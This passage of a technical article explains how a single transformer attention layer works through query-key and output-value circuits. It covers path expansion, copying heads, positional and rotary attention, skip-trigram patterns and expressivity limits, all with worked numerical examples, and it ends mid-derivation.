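# What a Single Attention Layer Can Compute: Query-Key Circuits, Output-Value Circuits and the Need for Depth

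## What an attention layer receives, computes and passes on

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (units of text from a fixed vocabulary) and, in its most common use, predicts the next token. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Kolaitis and Sengupta write in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) that it is at the core of essentially all large language models in use today. Only the attention layers carry information from one place in the text to another. Each attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its weights, usually analyse one head at a time. A single layer of heads is the smallest transformer that can use context, and it is simple enough for exact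 theorems about what it can compute.

### From a sentence to a prediction

A model might receive the text "Paris is in", which "France" would continue well. This example treats each word as one token, though real tokenisers often split words into pieces. The model looks up a vector of d numbers for each token, called its embedding. It must also have each token's position. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the older method, which adds a position vector to the embedding. According to the survey, current models typically use rotary embeddings instead, which introduce position later, inside the attention computation.

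There are now three vectors, one for each position. Every later part of the model reads these vectors and adds its own output to them, so the vector at a position is a running sum of the embedding and everything that the layers have contributed there. This running sum is the residual stream. A layer updates it twice, first with an attention block and then with a feed-forward block:

```
x_mid = x + attention(x)
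x_new = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)
```

The feed-forward block applies a linear map, a simple nonlinearity (in the original design, replacing negative numbers with zero) and a second linear map. It does this at each position separately. Information about "Paris" can therefore reach the position of "in" only through attention.

After the last layer, a linear map called the unembedding turns the vector at the final position into logits, which are unnormalised scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. A larger logit means a more probable next token.

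With no layers, the embedding of "in" would go straight to the unembedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that such a model can express only bigram statistics, meaning how often one token follows another. It could learn that "the" often follows "in", but it could not favour "France" over "Germany", because nothing about "Paris" reaches the last position. This direct path remains in every deeper transformer as one term of the sum.

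Elhage and colleagues leave out the feed-forward blocks for most of their analysis, which gives an attention-only transformer. Like Zhang and colleagues, they also leave out layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector to a standard spread. Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that layer normalisation can drastically change what a transformer can express, depending on how one models the normalisation.

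### Inside one head

A head works on pairs of positions. The destination is the position that is attending, here "in", and the sources are the positions it may read from. The head has four weight matrices. W_Q turns the destination's vector into a query, W_K turns each source's vector into a key, and W_V turns each source's vector into a value. W_O maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. For destination i and source j:

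```
q_i = W_Q x_i      k_j = W_K x_j      v_j = W_V x_j
s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_k
a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)
out_i = W_O Σ_j a_ij v_j
```

Here d_k is the length of the query and key vectors, and the score s_ij measures how well a query and key match. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d_k because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d_k. With d_k = 64, its typical size is 8, and they suspected that scores this large make the softmax's gradient almost zero during training.

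In a decoder-only transformer, a causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so each destination reads only from itself and earlier positions.

The third line of the formula is the softmax. It exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their total. The resulting weights, called the attention pattern, are positive and sum to one. Suppose the key width is 4, the query at "in" and the key at "Paris" are both (2, 0, 0, 0), and the other two keys start with a zero. The query's dot product with the "Paris" key is 4, and its dot products with the other two are 0. Dividing by √4 gives scores of (2, 0, 0). Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, which total 9.39.

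| Scores for "Paris", "is", "in" | Weights |
|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 |

In the middle row, the weight of "Paris" drops from 0.79 to 0.47 even though its score is unchanged. All sources share one denominator, so raising the score of one lowers the weights of the others. In the bottom row, every score is one higher than at the start, but the weights are the same because they depend only on the differences between scores.

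A head's attention weights always sum to one, so no choice of scores can switch the head off. It adds nothing only if W_O maps the weighted average of its values to zero. The same lead in score also gives a source less weight as the text gets longer. A source with score 2 among 99 others with score 0 gets a weight of 0.07, and it would need a score of about 5.9 to get back to 0.79.

The head multiplies the weighted average of the values by W_O and passes on the result. Suppose the value at "Paris" would raise the logit of "France" by 3 if its attention weight were 1, and the values at "is" and "in" don't affect the logits. Suppose also that the only possible continuations are "the", "France" and "Germany", and that the direct path gives them logits of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. Without the head, "France" has a probability of 0.15. The attention weight on "Paris" is 0.79, so the head adds 0.79 × 3, or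 about 2.4, to the logit of "France" and raises its probability to 0.66.

W_Q and W_K enter this calculation only through the attention weights, and W_V and W_O only through what the head writes, so one can split a head into two circuits and study them separately.

### Several heads, one input

Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads in each layer, with a residual stream of 512 numbers and 64 numbers per head. They described the layer in a form that suits fast hardware, joining the eight averaged value vectors end to end and multiplying the resulting long vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues observed that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results. The large matrix can be split into blocks of columns, one per head, and each block multiplies only the numbers from its own head.

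Suppose two heads produce the averaged values (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the output matrix has rows (1, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). Applying the matrix to the joined vector (1, 2, 3, 4) gives (1 + 6, 2 − 4) = (7, −2). Applying each head's two-column block separately and adding the results gives the same vector, since the left block maps (1, 2) to (1, 2) and the right block maps (3, 4) to (6, −4).

The output of an attention layer is a sum with one term per head. In a one-layer attention-only model without layer normalisation, each head also adds its own term to the logits, so removing a head changes them by exactly that term. The sum can still contain information that no single term reveals. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) starts from a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, in which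 a linear test could barely recover a certain odd-or-even property from any one head's output but recovered it almost perfectly from the heads combined.

The heads in a layer cannot use one another's results, because they all read the residual stream as it stood before the layer began. For example, a reader of "Ann Lee met Bob. Ann" would expect "Lee" next. One head could write at the position of "Lee" that the preceding token was "Ann", which is the information needed to find "Lee" from the last position. But this information is added to the residual stream only with the layer's outputs, after every head in the layer has read its input. A head in a second layer can use it, which is called composition.

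For the same reason, the attention outputs at earlier positions in a one-layer model do not affect the prediction at the last position. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) conclude in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that causal masking does not limit a single layer when only the last position produces the answer, since that position can attend to every position anyway. A feed-forward block after the heads does not remove the restriction either. It can combine the heads' outputs nonlinearly, but it acts on each position separately and cannot bring in information from other positions.

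### What "cannot" can mean

Claims that one layer cannot compute some function f differ in how they treat the input length n, the number of heads H, the embedding dimension d and the number of bits of numerical precision p. Kolaitis and Sengupta stress that n is not a property of the transformer. The same weights can run on inputs of any length, whereas H, d and p are properties of the model.

The strongest claim is that no weights let a layer compute a given function. The standard example is parity, or whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, prove that k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1 bits, however large d and p are. One head therefore cannot compute the exclusive or (XOR), which is the parity of two bits, but two heads can. This limit applies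 only when the number of heads is fixed, and the same paper shows that 2ⁿ heads are enough for every yes-or-no function of n bits. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that no single-layer transformer with fixed H and d computes parity at every length, even with a feed-forward block. The two results are consistent because the first needs an extra head for each extra bit.

A weaker claim is that no layer of reasonable size has weights that compute a given function. For 20 bits, the general construction of Rajaraman and colleagues uses 2²⁰ heads, over a million, and they show that almost all functions of n bits need at least on the order of 2ⁿ/n² heads. Other functions need far fewer. Majority, which is true when more than half of the bits are ones, needs only a single head that weights all the bits equally and a comparison of the average with one half.

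Whether one layer can do the "Ann Lee" task also depends on its size. This task, which the literature calls the induction heads task, is to find the last earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token after it. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that for one layer the product H·d·p must grow at least in proportion to n. Two layers can do the task with constant H and d and with p growing like the logarithm of n, provided that the vocabulary is no larger than n. Doubling the length of the text doubles the lower bound on H·d·p for one layer, while the two-layer model needs only a constant number of extra bits of precision. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) lists a similar limit for checking whether brackets balance. These bounds rule out only layers that are too small for the length of the text.

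Another claim is that suitable weights exist but training does not find them. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) remark in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* that most theory concerns what weights can encode, and little concerns what training can acquire. Parity also illustrates this gap. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that transformers with more than one layer can represent parity with the help of layer normalisation, but fail to learn it in practice.

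Their explanation is based on sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the output. Flipping any bit changes parity. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, had already proved that on long inputs, slightly changing the weights of a transformer that computes a highly sensitive function usually gives a much less sensitive one. Kövér and colleagues prove that, on long inputs, the weights that compute functions with very few inputs of sensitivity zero form a set with no volume, so random initialisation almost surely misses them. Surprisingly, this includes the function that simply outputs the first bit. The theorem does not cover majority, which transformers learned reliably in their experiments. The theorem applies to random starting weights and not to gradient descent, but experiments showed that the preference for low sensitivity was still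 present after training.

Training can also fail for reasons that have little to do with attention. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) describes an artificial language in which every sequence repeats one symbol. Hand-chosen weights can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero for any vocabulary size, but training gets harder as the vocabulary grows. The paper attributes this to the way gradients pass back through the output layer.

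A stalled training run is therefore poor evidence that a layer lacks the capacity for a task. Kozachinskiy and colleagues list overfitting and a rugged loss surface as possible causes alongside missing capacity, and the accuracy curve alone is not enough to distinguish them. A proof that no suitable weights exist does rule out success by any training method, but only for the architecture in the theorem. With an extra head or a feed-forward block, the theorem may no longer apply. Hand-built weights that perform a task also do not show that a trained model performs it the same way.

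When a model predicts "France" after "Paris is in", or "Lee" after the second "Ann", the practical question is whether one attention layer could produce that behaviour at the input lengths that occur, with the model's number of heads, dimension and precision. If it could not, the next question is whether the behaviour requires more heads, a feed-forward block, or a second layer that can use the first layer's output.

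## Computing the query-key and output-value circuits of a head

The individual entries of a head's four weight matrices mean little, so Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrices in pairs and extend each product to the vocabulary. This gives one table for which tokens the head reads from and another for how it changes the logits. The procedure is exact for a one-layer attention-only model without biases or layer normalisation.

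### From four matrices to two

Let x be the whole residual stream, written as a matrix with d rows and one column per position. W_V and W_O multiply x from the left, so they change the vector at each position without mixing positions. The attention pattern A multiplies from the right and mixes positions without changing what the vectors contain. Menon (2025), in *Some Structures in Transformer Architectures*, writes the head's output as an ordinary matrix product, and Elhage and colleagues write the same thing with the symbol ⊗:

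```
h(x) = W_O W_V x Aᵀ
h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x      A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)
```

The operator A ⊗ W applies W to the vector at every position and averages across positions with the weights in A. The order of these two steps doesn't matter, because both are linear once A is known. This is why W_O and W_V can be multiplied together, even though the head applies W_V, averages the resulting values, and then applies W_O.

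The entry inside the softmax for destination i and source j is x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, the dot product of query and key from before. For each destination, the softmax normalizes over the sources that the causal mask allows. The formula omits the division by √d_k, which can be absorbed into W_Q.

The head now depends on only two matrices, both of size d by d:

```
W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K      W_OV = W_O W_V
```

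Different sets of weights can give the same two products. For example, doubling W_Q and halving W_K leaves every score unchanged. More generally, Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, shows that multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix S has no effect on the scores if W_K is multiplied by the inverse transpose of S. The same kind of change is possible for W_V and W_O. For a head of width 64 in a model with d = 768, W_Q and W_K together hold 98,304 numbers, and 4,096 degrees of freedom among them have no effect on the scores. A single component of a query, such as the seventh, therefore has no fixed meaning, since an equivalent head could have something else there.

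Both products also have low rank, meaning that their rows span far fewer directions than their size suggests. W_QK in this example has 768 × 768 entries, but its rank is at most 64 because queries and keys have only 64 numbers each. W_OV also has rank at most 64 because values are the same size. W_V maps at least 704 of the 768 directions in the residual stream to zero, so the head cannot move information stored there. The head can write only in the 64 or fewer directions that W_O can produce.

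The products are for analysis, and nobody runs a model in this form. Elhage and colleagues call it "horribly inefficient", since multiplying by two thin matrices takes much less computation than multiplying by one large square one.

### Expanding the model into paths

In a one-layer attention-only model, three operations turn tokens into logits: the embedding W_E, the attention layer and the unembedding W_U. Let t_i be a vector with a one in the row of the token at position i and zeros elsewhere, and let t be the matrix of all these columns. With Id for "leave unchanged", the model is

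```
logits = (Id ⊗ W_U) (Id + Σ_h A_h ⊗ W_OV,h) (Id ⊗ W_E) t
```

The middle bracket is a sum because the layer adds its heads' outputs to the residual stream. To multiply out the brackets one needs a single rule, (A ⊗ B)(C ⊗ D) = AC ⊗ BD, which keeps the mixing of positions apart from the changes to vectors. The result is the path expansion:

```
logits = (Id ⊗ W_U W_E) t + Σ_h (A_h ⊗ W_U W_OV,h W_E) t
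```

The first term is the direct path, and each head adds one more. At destination i, head h adds Σ_j a_ij · (W_U W_OV W_E) t_j to the logits, where j ranges over the sources.

The scores expand in the same way. Since x_i = W_E t_i, the score for a pair of positions is t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E) t_j. Each head therefore has two matrices with one row and one column per vocabulary token:

| Matrix | Row | Column | Entry |
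|---|---|---|---|
| W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E | destination token | source token | attention score |
| W_U W_OV W_E | output token | source token | change in the output token's logit at an attention weight of 1 |

In both matrices, each column corresponds to a source token. The second matrix is easy to transpose by mistake. Menon does so in one remark, which treats the row as the source token, although his definition implies that it is the column. With this mistake, a head that raises the logit of "France" after reading "Paris" would appear to raise the logit of "Paris" after reading "France".

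### A four-token example

Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "saw", and the text is "the cat saw the". A good prediction would favour "cat" over "dog", because "cat" has already appeared. The residual stream has three dimensions. The first is 1 for nouns, the second separates "cat" from "dog", and the third separates "the" from "saw". The single head has width 1, so each of its weight matrices is a single row or column.

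```
         the  cat  dog  saw
W_E =  [  0    1    1    0 ]        W_U =  the [ 0   0  -1 ]
       [  0    1   -1    0 ]               cat [ 0   1   1 ]
       [  1    0    0   -1 ]               dog [ 0  -1   1 ]

saw [ 2   0   0 ]

W_Q = [ 0  0  3 ]    W_K = [ 1  0  0 ]
W_V = [ 0  3  0 ]    W_O = [ 0  1  0 ]ᵀ
```

The query of "the" is 3, and the key of either noun is 1. The other two tokens have a key of 0. Multiplying queries by keys for all pairs gives the query-key matrix:

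| Destination | the | cat | dog | saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| saw | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The head gives nouns higher attention scores when the query token is "the" and lower scores when it is "saw". When the query token is a noun, the head does not favor any token. For the output-value matrix, the source token "cat" has the embedding (1, 1, 0), which W_V maps to a value of 3 and W_O then maps to (0, 3, 0). W_U then adds 3 to the logit of "cat" and subtracts 3 from that of "dog".

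| Output | the | cat | dog | saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| saw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both matrices have rank 1, as a head of width 1 requires, so the non-zero rows of each matrix are multiples of one another.

At the last position, the destination is "the" and the sources are "the", "cat", "saw" and "the". The first row of the query-key matrix gives them scores of 0, 3, 0 and 0. The exponentials are 1, 20.09, 1 and 1, which total 23.09, so "cat" gets a weight of 0.870 and each of the others gets 0.043. Only the "cat" column of the output-value matrix matters, because the columns for "the" and "saw" are zero. The head adds 0.870 × 3 = 2.61 to the logit of "cat" and subtracts the same amount from the logit of "dog".

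| Next token | Direct path | Head | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.01 |
| cat | 1 | 2.61 | 3.61 | 0.96 |
| dog | 1 | −2.61 | −1.61 | 0.01 |
| saw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

The direct path alone would give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.40 each. Its weights encode that a noun follows "the", but it receives no information about the earlier noun.

If the text were "the saw the", all three scores would be 0, so the head would spread its attention evenly but write nothing, because neither token has a value. An attention pattern can therefore show large weights where the head has no effect. To account for this, Elhage and colleagues multiply each weight in their plots by the length of the value vector at the source. They note that heads sometimes use certain tokens as a resting position when nothing in the text matches, and that the values there are small.

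### Freezing the attention pattern

The softmax is the only nonlinear step in this model, and it affects the logits only through A. Elhage and colleagues therefore propose running the model twice. The first run records every head's attention pattern, and the second uses the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. With A fixed, every operation in the path expansion is a matrix multiplication, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens. Each source contributes its column of the output-value matrix multiplied by its recorded weight, and these contributions add exactly.

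Two destinations that give a source the same weight therefore receive the same contribution from it, whatever scores led to that weight.

The frozen model can't be used to predict what happens when the text changes. Suppose "dog" replaces the first word of the example, giving "dog cat saw the". With the old weights, "dog" gets a weight of 0.043 and reduces the boost to "cat" by only 0.13, to 2.48. In the real model, "dog" and "cat" both score 3, so each gets a weight of 0.476. Their contributions cancel, and the head has no effect on the logit of "cat". Freezing is sound for dividing up the logits of a text that the model has already processed, but a different text requires recomputing the attention.

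### Recognising a copying head

The example head copies tokens, so reading "cat" raises the logit of "cat" and reading "dog" raises the logit of "dog". Checking this by eye is impractical with 50,000 tokens, so Elhage and colleagues use the eigenvalues of the output-value matrix M = W_U W_OV W_E. An eigenvector of M is a combination of tokens that M maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is a positive real number, reading the combination raises the logits of the same combination.

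In the example, the vector with +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog" is an eigenvector of M. M maps these entries to +6 and −6, so the eigenvalue is 6. The other three eigenvalues are 0. An eigenvector in a trained model usually has entries of both signs too, so it describes two groups of tokens, such as singular and plural words. With a positive eigenvalue, each group raises its own members and lowers those of the other.

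It isn't necessary to build M to find its eigenvalues. The products AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so one can move W_U W_O from the front to the back:

```
M = (W_U W_O)(W_V W_E)        small matrix = (W_V W_E)(W_U W_O)
```

The small matrix is 64 by 64 for a head of width 64. In the example it is the single number 3 × 1 + (−3) × (−1) = 6. To compare heads, one can divide the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. The ratio is 1 if all non-zero eigenvalues are positive real numbers, and near 0 if positive and negative ones roughly cancel.

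A random matrix should have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones. Elhage and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of their randomly initialised heads roughly fit this pattern. After training, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model appeared to be copying significantly, and the largest entries of the expanded matrices also suggested copying. The query-key circuits of these heads mostly attended to tokens that could plausibly come next, much as "the" attends to nouns in the example. The count comes from one small attention-only model, so it can't be used to estimate how common copying is in large models.

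The statistic can mislead because the eigenvectors of M need not be at right angles. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, with columns as sources:

```
M =  A [ 4  -2 ]
     B [ 3  -1 ]
```

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to B lowers B's own logit by 1. The eigenvectors, (2, 3) and (1, 1), are only about 11 degrees apart. When eigenvectors are this close to parallel, a matrix with positive eigenvalues can do the opposite of copying for a particular token. The diagonal of M is a more direct check because it holds each token's effect on its own logit. Here the diagonal entries are 4 and −1, and the negative one is B's.

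The diagonal entries and the eigenvalues have the same sum, which is the trace of the matrix (3 in this case). A positive sum means that tokens raise themselves on average. But a token can raise itself by 2 and a hundred others by 5, which the diagonal doesn't show. Elhage and colleagues therefore also suggest counting how often a token raises itself more than any other, or is among the few it raises most. They don't regard any of these measures as a full definition of copying. In slightly larger models they often saw heads that carried over gender, number or tense from nearby words, which is copying in some sense but not of tokens.

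Some heads that mainly attend to their own position have large negative eigenvalues in W_OV. The same researchers suspect that these heads delete information from the residual stream by writing its negative.

### Attending by position

The example head gives both occurrences of "the" the same score because its input contains no positional information, and no choice of weights would change this. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proves that a head without positional encoding cannot learn to attend to the previous token reliably. The counterexample uses repeated tokens, which have identical keys and so must receive equal attention.

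If the model adds a position vector p to each token's embedding e, the score splits into four parts:

```
(e_i + p_i)ᵀ W_QK (e_j + p_j) =
    e_iᵀ W_QK e_j + e_iᵀ W_QK p_j + p_iᵀ W_QK e_j + p_iᵀ W_QK p_j
```

The first part is the vocabulary matrix from before. The last part depends only on the two positions. A head in which this part dominates is called a positional head. Elhage and colleagues found a few positional heads in their one-layer models, including one that attended to either the current or the previous token.

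Such a head can use rotation to attend to a relative position. Suppose two dimensions of the residual stream encode position i as (cos i, sin i), a point that moves one radian around a circle with each token. If W_QK rotates the source's point forward by one radian and scales it by 10, its dot product with the destination's point gives a score of 10 cos(i − j − 1) for destination i and source j. This score is highest when the source is exactly one position back.

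| Source | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| current token | 5.4 | 0.01 |
| one back | 10.0 | 0.98 |
| two back | 5.4 | 0.01 |
| three back | −4.2 | 0.00 |

In a longer text, this head would also attend strongly to a token further back. The circle closes after about 6.3 tokens, so a source seven positions back scores 9.6, almost as much as the previous token. Sinusoidal encodings avoid this by using many pairs of dimensions that rotate at different speeds, so the two sources have clearly different angles in a slower pair. A head can also combine position with content. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, published exercises alongside the framework, and one is to design a head that attends to tokens similar to the current one but avoids the current position. The solution uses four dimensions of the query and key for content and four for position, and the two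 scores add.

Position vectors in the residual stream also reach the values, so the head writes an extra term, a_ij W_OV p_j. Elhage and colleagues avoided this term in their models by adding the position vectors only to the inputs of W_Q and W_K.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

With 50,000 tokens, each expanded matrix has 2.5 billion entries, so it is better to keep the factors separate. For a head of width 64, W_U W_O and W_V W_E together hold 6.4 million numbers, and one can compute any single column of the output-value matrix from them when needed. One shortcut for factored matrices, moving a factor from the front of the product to the back, preserves eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm, a measure of the matrix's overall size. Elhage and colleagues had to correct a diagram of how heads in two layers interact because their software had used this shortcut for norms as well.

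Large entries in the query-key matrix are also hard to interpret. Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores in the same row, so scores can't be compared directly across rows. If four sources all score 50 for one destination, each gets a weight of 0.25. If they score 3, 0, 0 and 0 for another, the first source gets 0.87. Sorting the matrix by score would put the first destination at the top, even though it weights all four sources equally. Subtracting each row's mean removes any constant added to all its scores, but it doesn't settle how to compare rows, because the weights also depend on which other tokens the text contains. Elhage and colleagues see no clearly right way to normalise the rows.

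Biases mostly simplify. With a query bias b_Q and a key bias b_K, the score gains three terms:

```
(W_Q x_i + b_Q)·(W_K x_j + b_K) =
    x_iᵀ W_QK x_j + b_Q·W_K x_j + b_K·W_Q x_i + b_Q·b_K
```

The last two terms are the same for every source, so the softmax cancels them and the key bias has no effect. The query bias gives some source tokens higher scores for every destination, so an analyst who leaves it out may miss much of what the head attends to. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) reaches the same conclusions and adds that a value bias contributes a constant vector whatever the attention pattern, because the weights sum to one.

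Layer normalisation is harder to remove. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by learned gains are linear steps that one can merge into the neighbouring matrices, but the division uses each vector's own standard deviation. In the first layer, Elhage and colleagues normalise every token's embedding before building the matrices, which is exact when the residual stream contains only the token's embedding at that point. The normalisation before the unembedding acts on the sum of the direct path and all the heads. It scales every term at a given position by the same factor, so one can still compare heads there, but removing a head changes the factor for the rest.

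Rotary position encoding does away with the single query-key matrix. It splits queries and keys into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. As Barbero and colleagues write it, the score is q_iᵀ R^(j−i) k_j, where R rotates every pair by one step. There is then a separate matrix for each distance between destination and source:

```
W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ R^(j−i) W_K W_E
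```

How much these matrices differ depends on which pairs the head uses. In the standard setting, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. Suppose a query and key score 3 at distance zero. If the score comes only from the fastest pair, it drops to 1.6 at distance one and −3.0 at distance three. If it comes only from the slowest pair, it is still 3.0 at distance 100.

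Barbero and colleagues found that the language model Gemma 7B mostly uses the slow pairs, which they suspect carry information about meaning. The exceptions were positional heads, such as two in the first layer that stood out for using the fastest pairs. One attended to the current token and the other to the previous token.

An analyst who computes W_QᵀW_K without the rotation will miss such heads. Reordering the dimensions of W_Q and W_K in the same way leaves their product unchanged but assigns the dimensions to different rotation speeds, so two heads with identical products can attend to different positions. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) uses this reordering as a control. It also finds that, in three rotary models, heads that attend more to the previous token tend to have a larger share of their score that depends on the direction of the offset, with correlations between 0.42 and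 0.53.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) recovers a fixed query-key matrix by first applying a position-dependent transformation to the residual-stream vectors. The ordinary product of the query and key weights then gives the correct scores. Standard rotary encoding does not rotate the values, so the output-value circuit is already a single fixed matrix, W_OV. *RoVE* (2026) uses this fixed matrix in its analysis of the one-layer case, before proposing to rotate the values too.

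Both vocabulary matrices also assume that the head reads embeddings directly and that its output goes straight to the unembedding, but in a deeper model other layers come in between. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, examined a conventional 12-layer model with 125 million parameters as it continued "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". When projected onto the vocabulary, the outputs of some feed-forward units formed recognisable groups, such as superlatives, but those of the attention heads favoured incoherent tokens and ranked "worst" below 44,000th place. This evidence comes from a single sentence, and Oskin uses it to motivate his own design. Still, an unreadable output-value matrix in a deep model may mean only that later layers use what the head writes.

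## Reading three-token patterns from the weights, and where the reading fails

Both vocabulary matrices of a head have one column per source token, so an analyst can read the two columns for a source token A together. One column gives A's attention score from each destination token B, and the other gives A's effect on the logit of each output token C. Elhage and colleagues call the combination of A, B and C a skip-trigram, written "A ... B C". A appears somewhere before the current token B, and the head changes the logit of C as the next token.

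### Pairing the two entries

Tokenisers usually attach a space to the front of a word. The name " Ralph", with its space, is then a single token, but after an opening quotation mark there is no space, and the name splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads in the 2021 models have a large query-key entry for destination "R" and source " Ralph", and a large output-value entry for source " Ralph" and output "alph". Together these entries give the skip-trigram " Ralph ... R alph". A model with such a head can complete the split name if " Ralph" appeared earlier in the text.

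To find these patterns, Elhage and colleagues fix a source token and list the largest entries in its two columns. In their table, the top destinations for the source "perfect" are "are", "looks", "is" and "provides", and the top outputs are "perfect", "super", "absolute" and "pure". Any destination can pair with any output, so these eight entries give sixteen skip-trigrams, including "perfect ... looks super".

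Other patterns make sense only with outside knowledge. In "Israel ... K nes", the last two tokens begin "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. In another pattern, an earlier "lambda" makes "lambda" more likely after a dollar sign and a backslash, which is how one writes the Greek letter in the typesetting language LaTeX. Elhage and colleagues recommend typing a puzzling pattern into a search engine and looking at the suggested completions.

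A missing pattern is weaker evidence than a present one. A head may have a zero entry only because another head already attends to the same token and has the same effect.

### One head and two phrases

A single head can't choose which of the sixteen combinations to keep. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a head that raises both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". Let a_in and a_at be the attention weights on "keep" when the current token is "in" or "at", and let m and b be the entries for "mind" and "bay" in the "keep" column of the output-value matrix. Then "keep" adds these amounts to the logits:

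```
               mind        bay
after "in"     a_in · m    a_in · b
after "at"     a_at · m    a_at · b
```

Attention weights are never negative, so the head raises "mind" after "in" only if a_in and m are both positive, and it raises "bay" after "at" only if a_at and b are both positive. If the head does both, all four numbers are positive, so it also raises "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind".

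The head cannot even favour the right word in each case. It changes the logit of "mind" minus the logit of "bay" by a_in(m − b) after "in" and by a_at(m − b) after "at". Each is a non-negative weight times the same fixed number, so the query-key circuit can change the size of the effect but cannot reverse its sign. If m is larger than b, the head favours "mind" in both places.

The derivation is exact for logits. A token's probability also depends on the logits of the other tokens, so the head can raise the logit of "bay" after "in" and still lower its probability if it raises the logit of "mind" much more. The odds of "bay" still rise relative to any token whose logit the head doesn't change.

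Elhage and colleagues call such cases bugs, though they think the correct phrases probably help the model's predictions more than the wrong ones hurt them. Their published examples are slightly cherry-picked, but they report that similar errors are very common in the expanded weights. They did not measure how much the errors increase prediction loss.

The direct path can hide the error, because it depends on the current token and can favour "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". Suppose the attention weight on "keep" is 0.75 and both m and b are 4, so the head adds 3 to each word. After "in", with "the" as the only other candidate:

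| Next token | Direct path | Head | Total | Probability without head | Probability with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| mind | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| bay | −2 | 3 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.035 |

If the direct path's values for "mind" and "bay" are swapped after "at", then "bay" is the top prediction there, with the same probability of 0.71. Checking only the top prediction reveals no error, even though the head has made "keep ... in bay" six times as likely.

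A head can produce a similar correction itself by attending to the current token. Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, gives an example with one head and six facts about where three people were born and where they live. Astrid was born in Singapore and lives in Malaysia, while Bernard was born and lives in Singapore, and Colin was born and lives in Malaysia. The input is a name followed by "born_in" or "lives_in". All the query-key scores are equal, so each of the two tokens gets a weight of one half. The output-value matrix is:

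| Output | Astrid | Bernard | Colin | born_in | lives_in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Singapore | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

For "Colin born_in", the logits are 2 for Malaysia and 1 for Singapore, so Colin's entry outweighs the one for "born_in". For "Astrid born_in" they are 0 and 1, and for "Astrid lives_in" they are 1 and 0. The head gets all six facts right. But the "Astrid" column contains only zeros, so a search for skip-trigrams starting with "Astrid" would find nothing. The model completes her facts correctly because it defaults to Singapore after "born_in" and to Malaysia after "lives_in".

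### What a second head adds

Two heads can handle the "keep" phrases without the error. One attends to "keep" only after "in" and raises only "mind". The other attends to "keep" only after "at" and raises only "bay". When a head is not attending to "keep", it can attend to a token whose value is zero.

The general limit follows from the same products. Fix the source token and all the attention weights. Let a_h(B) be the weight that head h gives the source when the current token is B, and let o_h(C) be the source's output-value entry for C. The source's total contribution is

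```
T(B, C) = a_1(B) o_1(C) + a_2(B) o_2(C) + ... + a_H(B) o_H(C)
```

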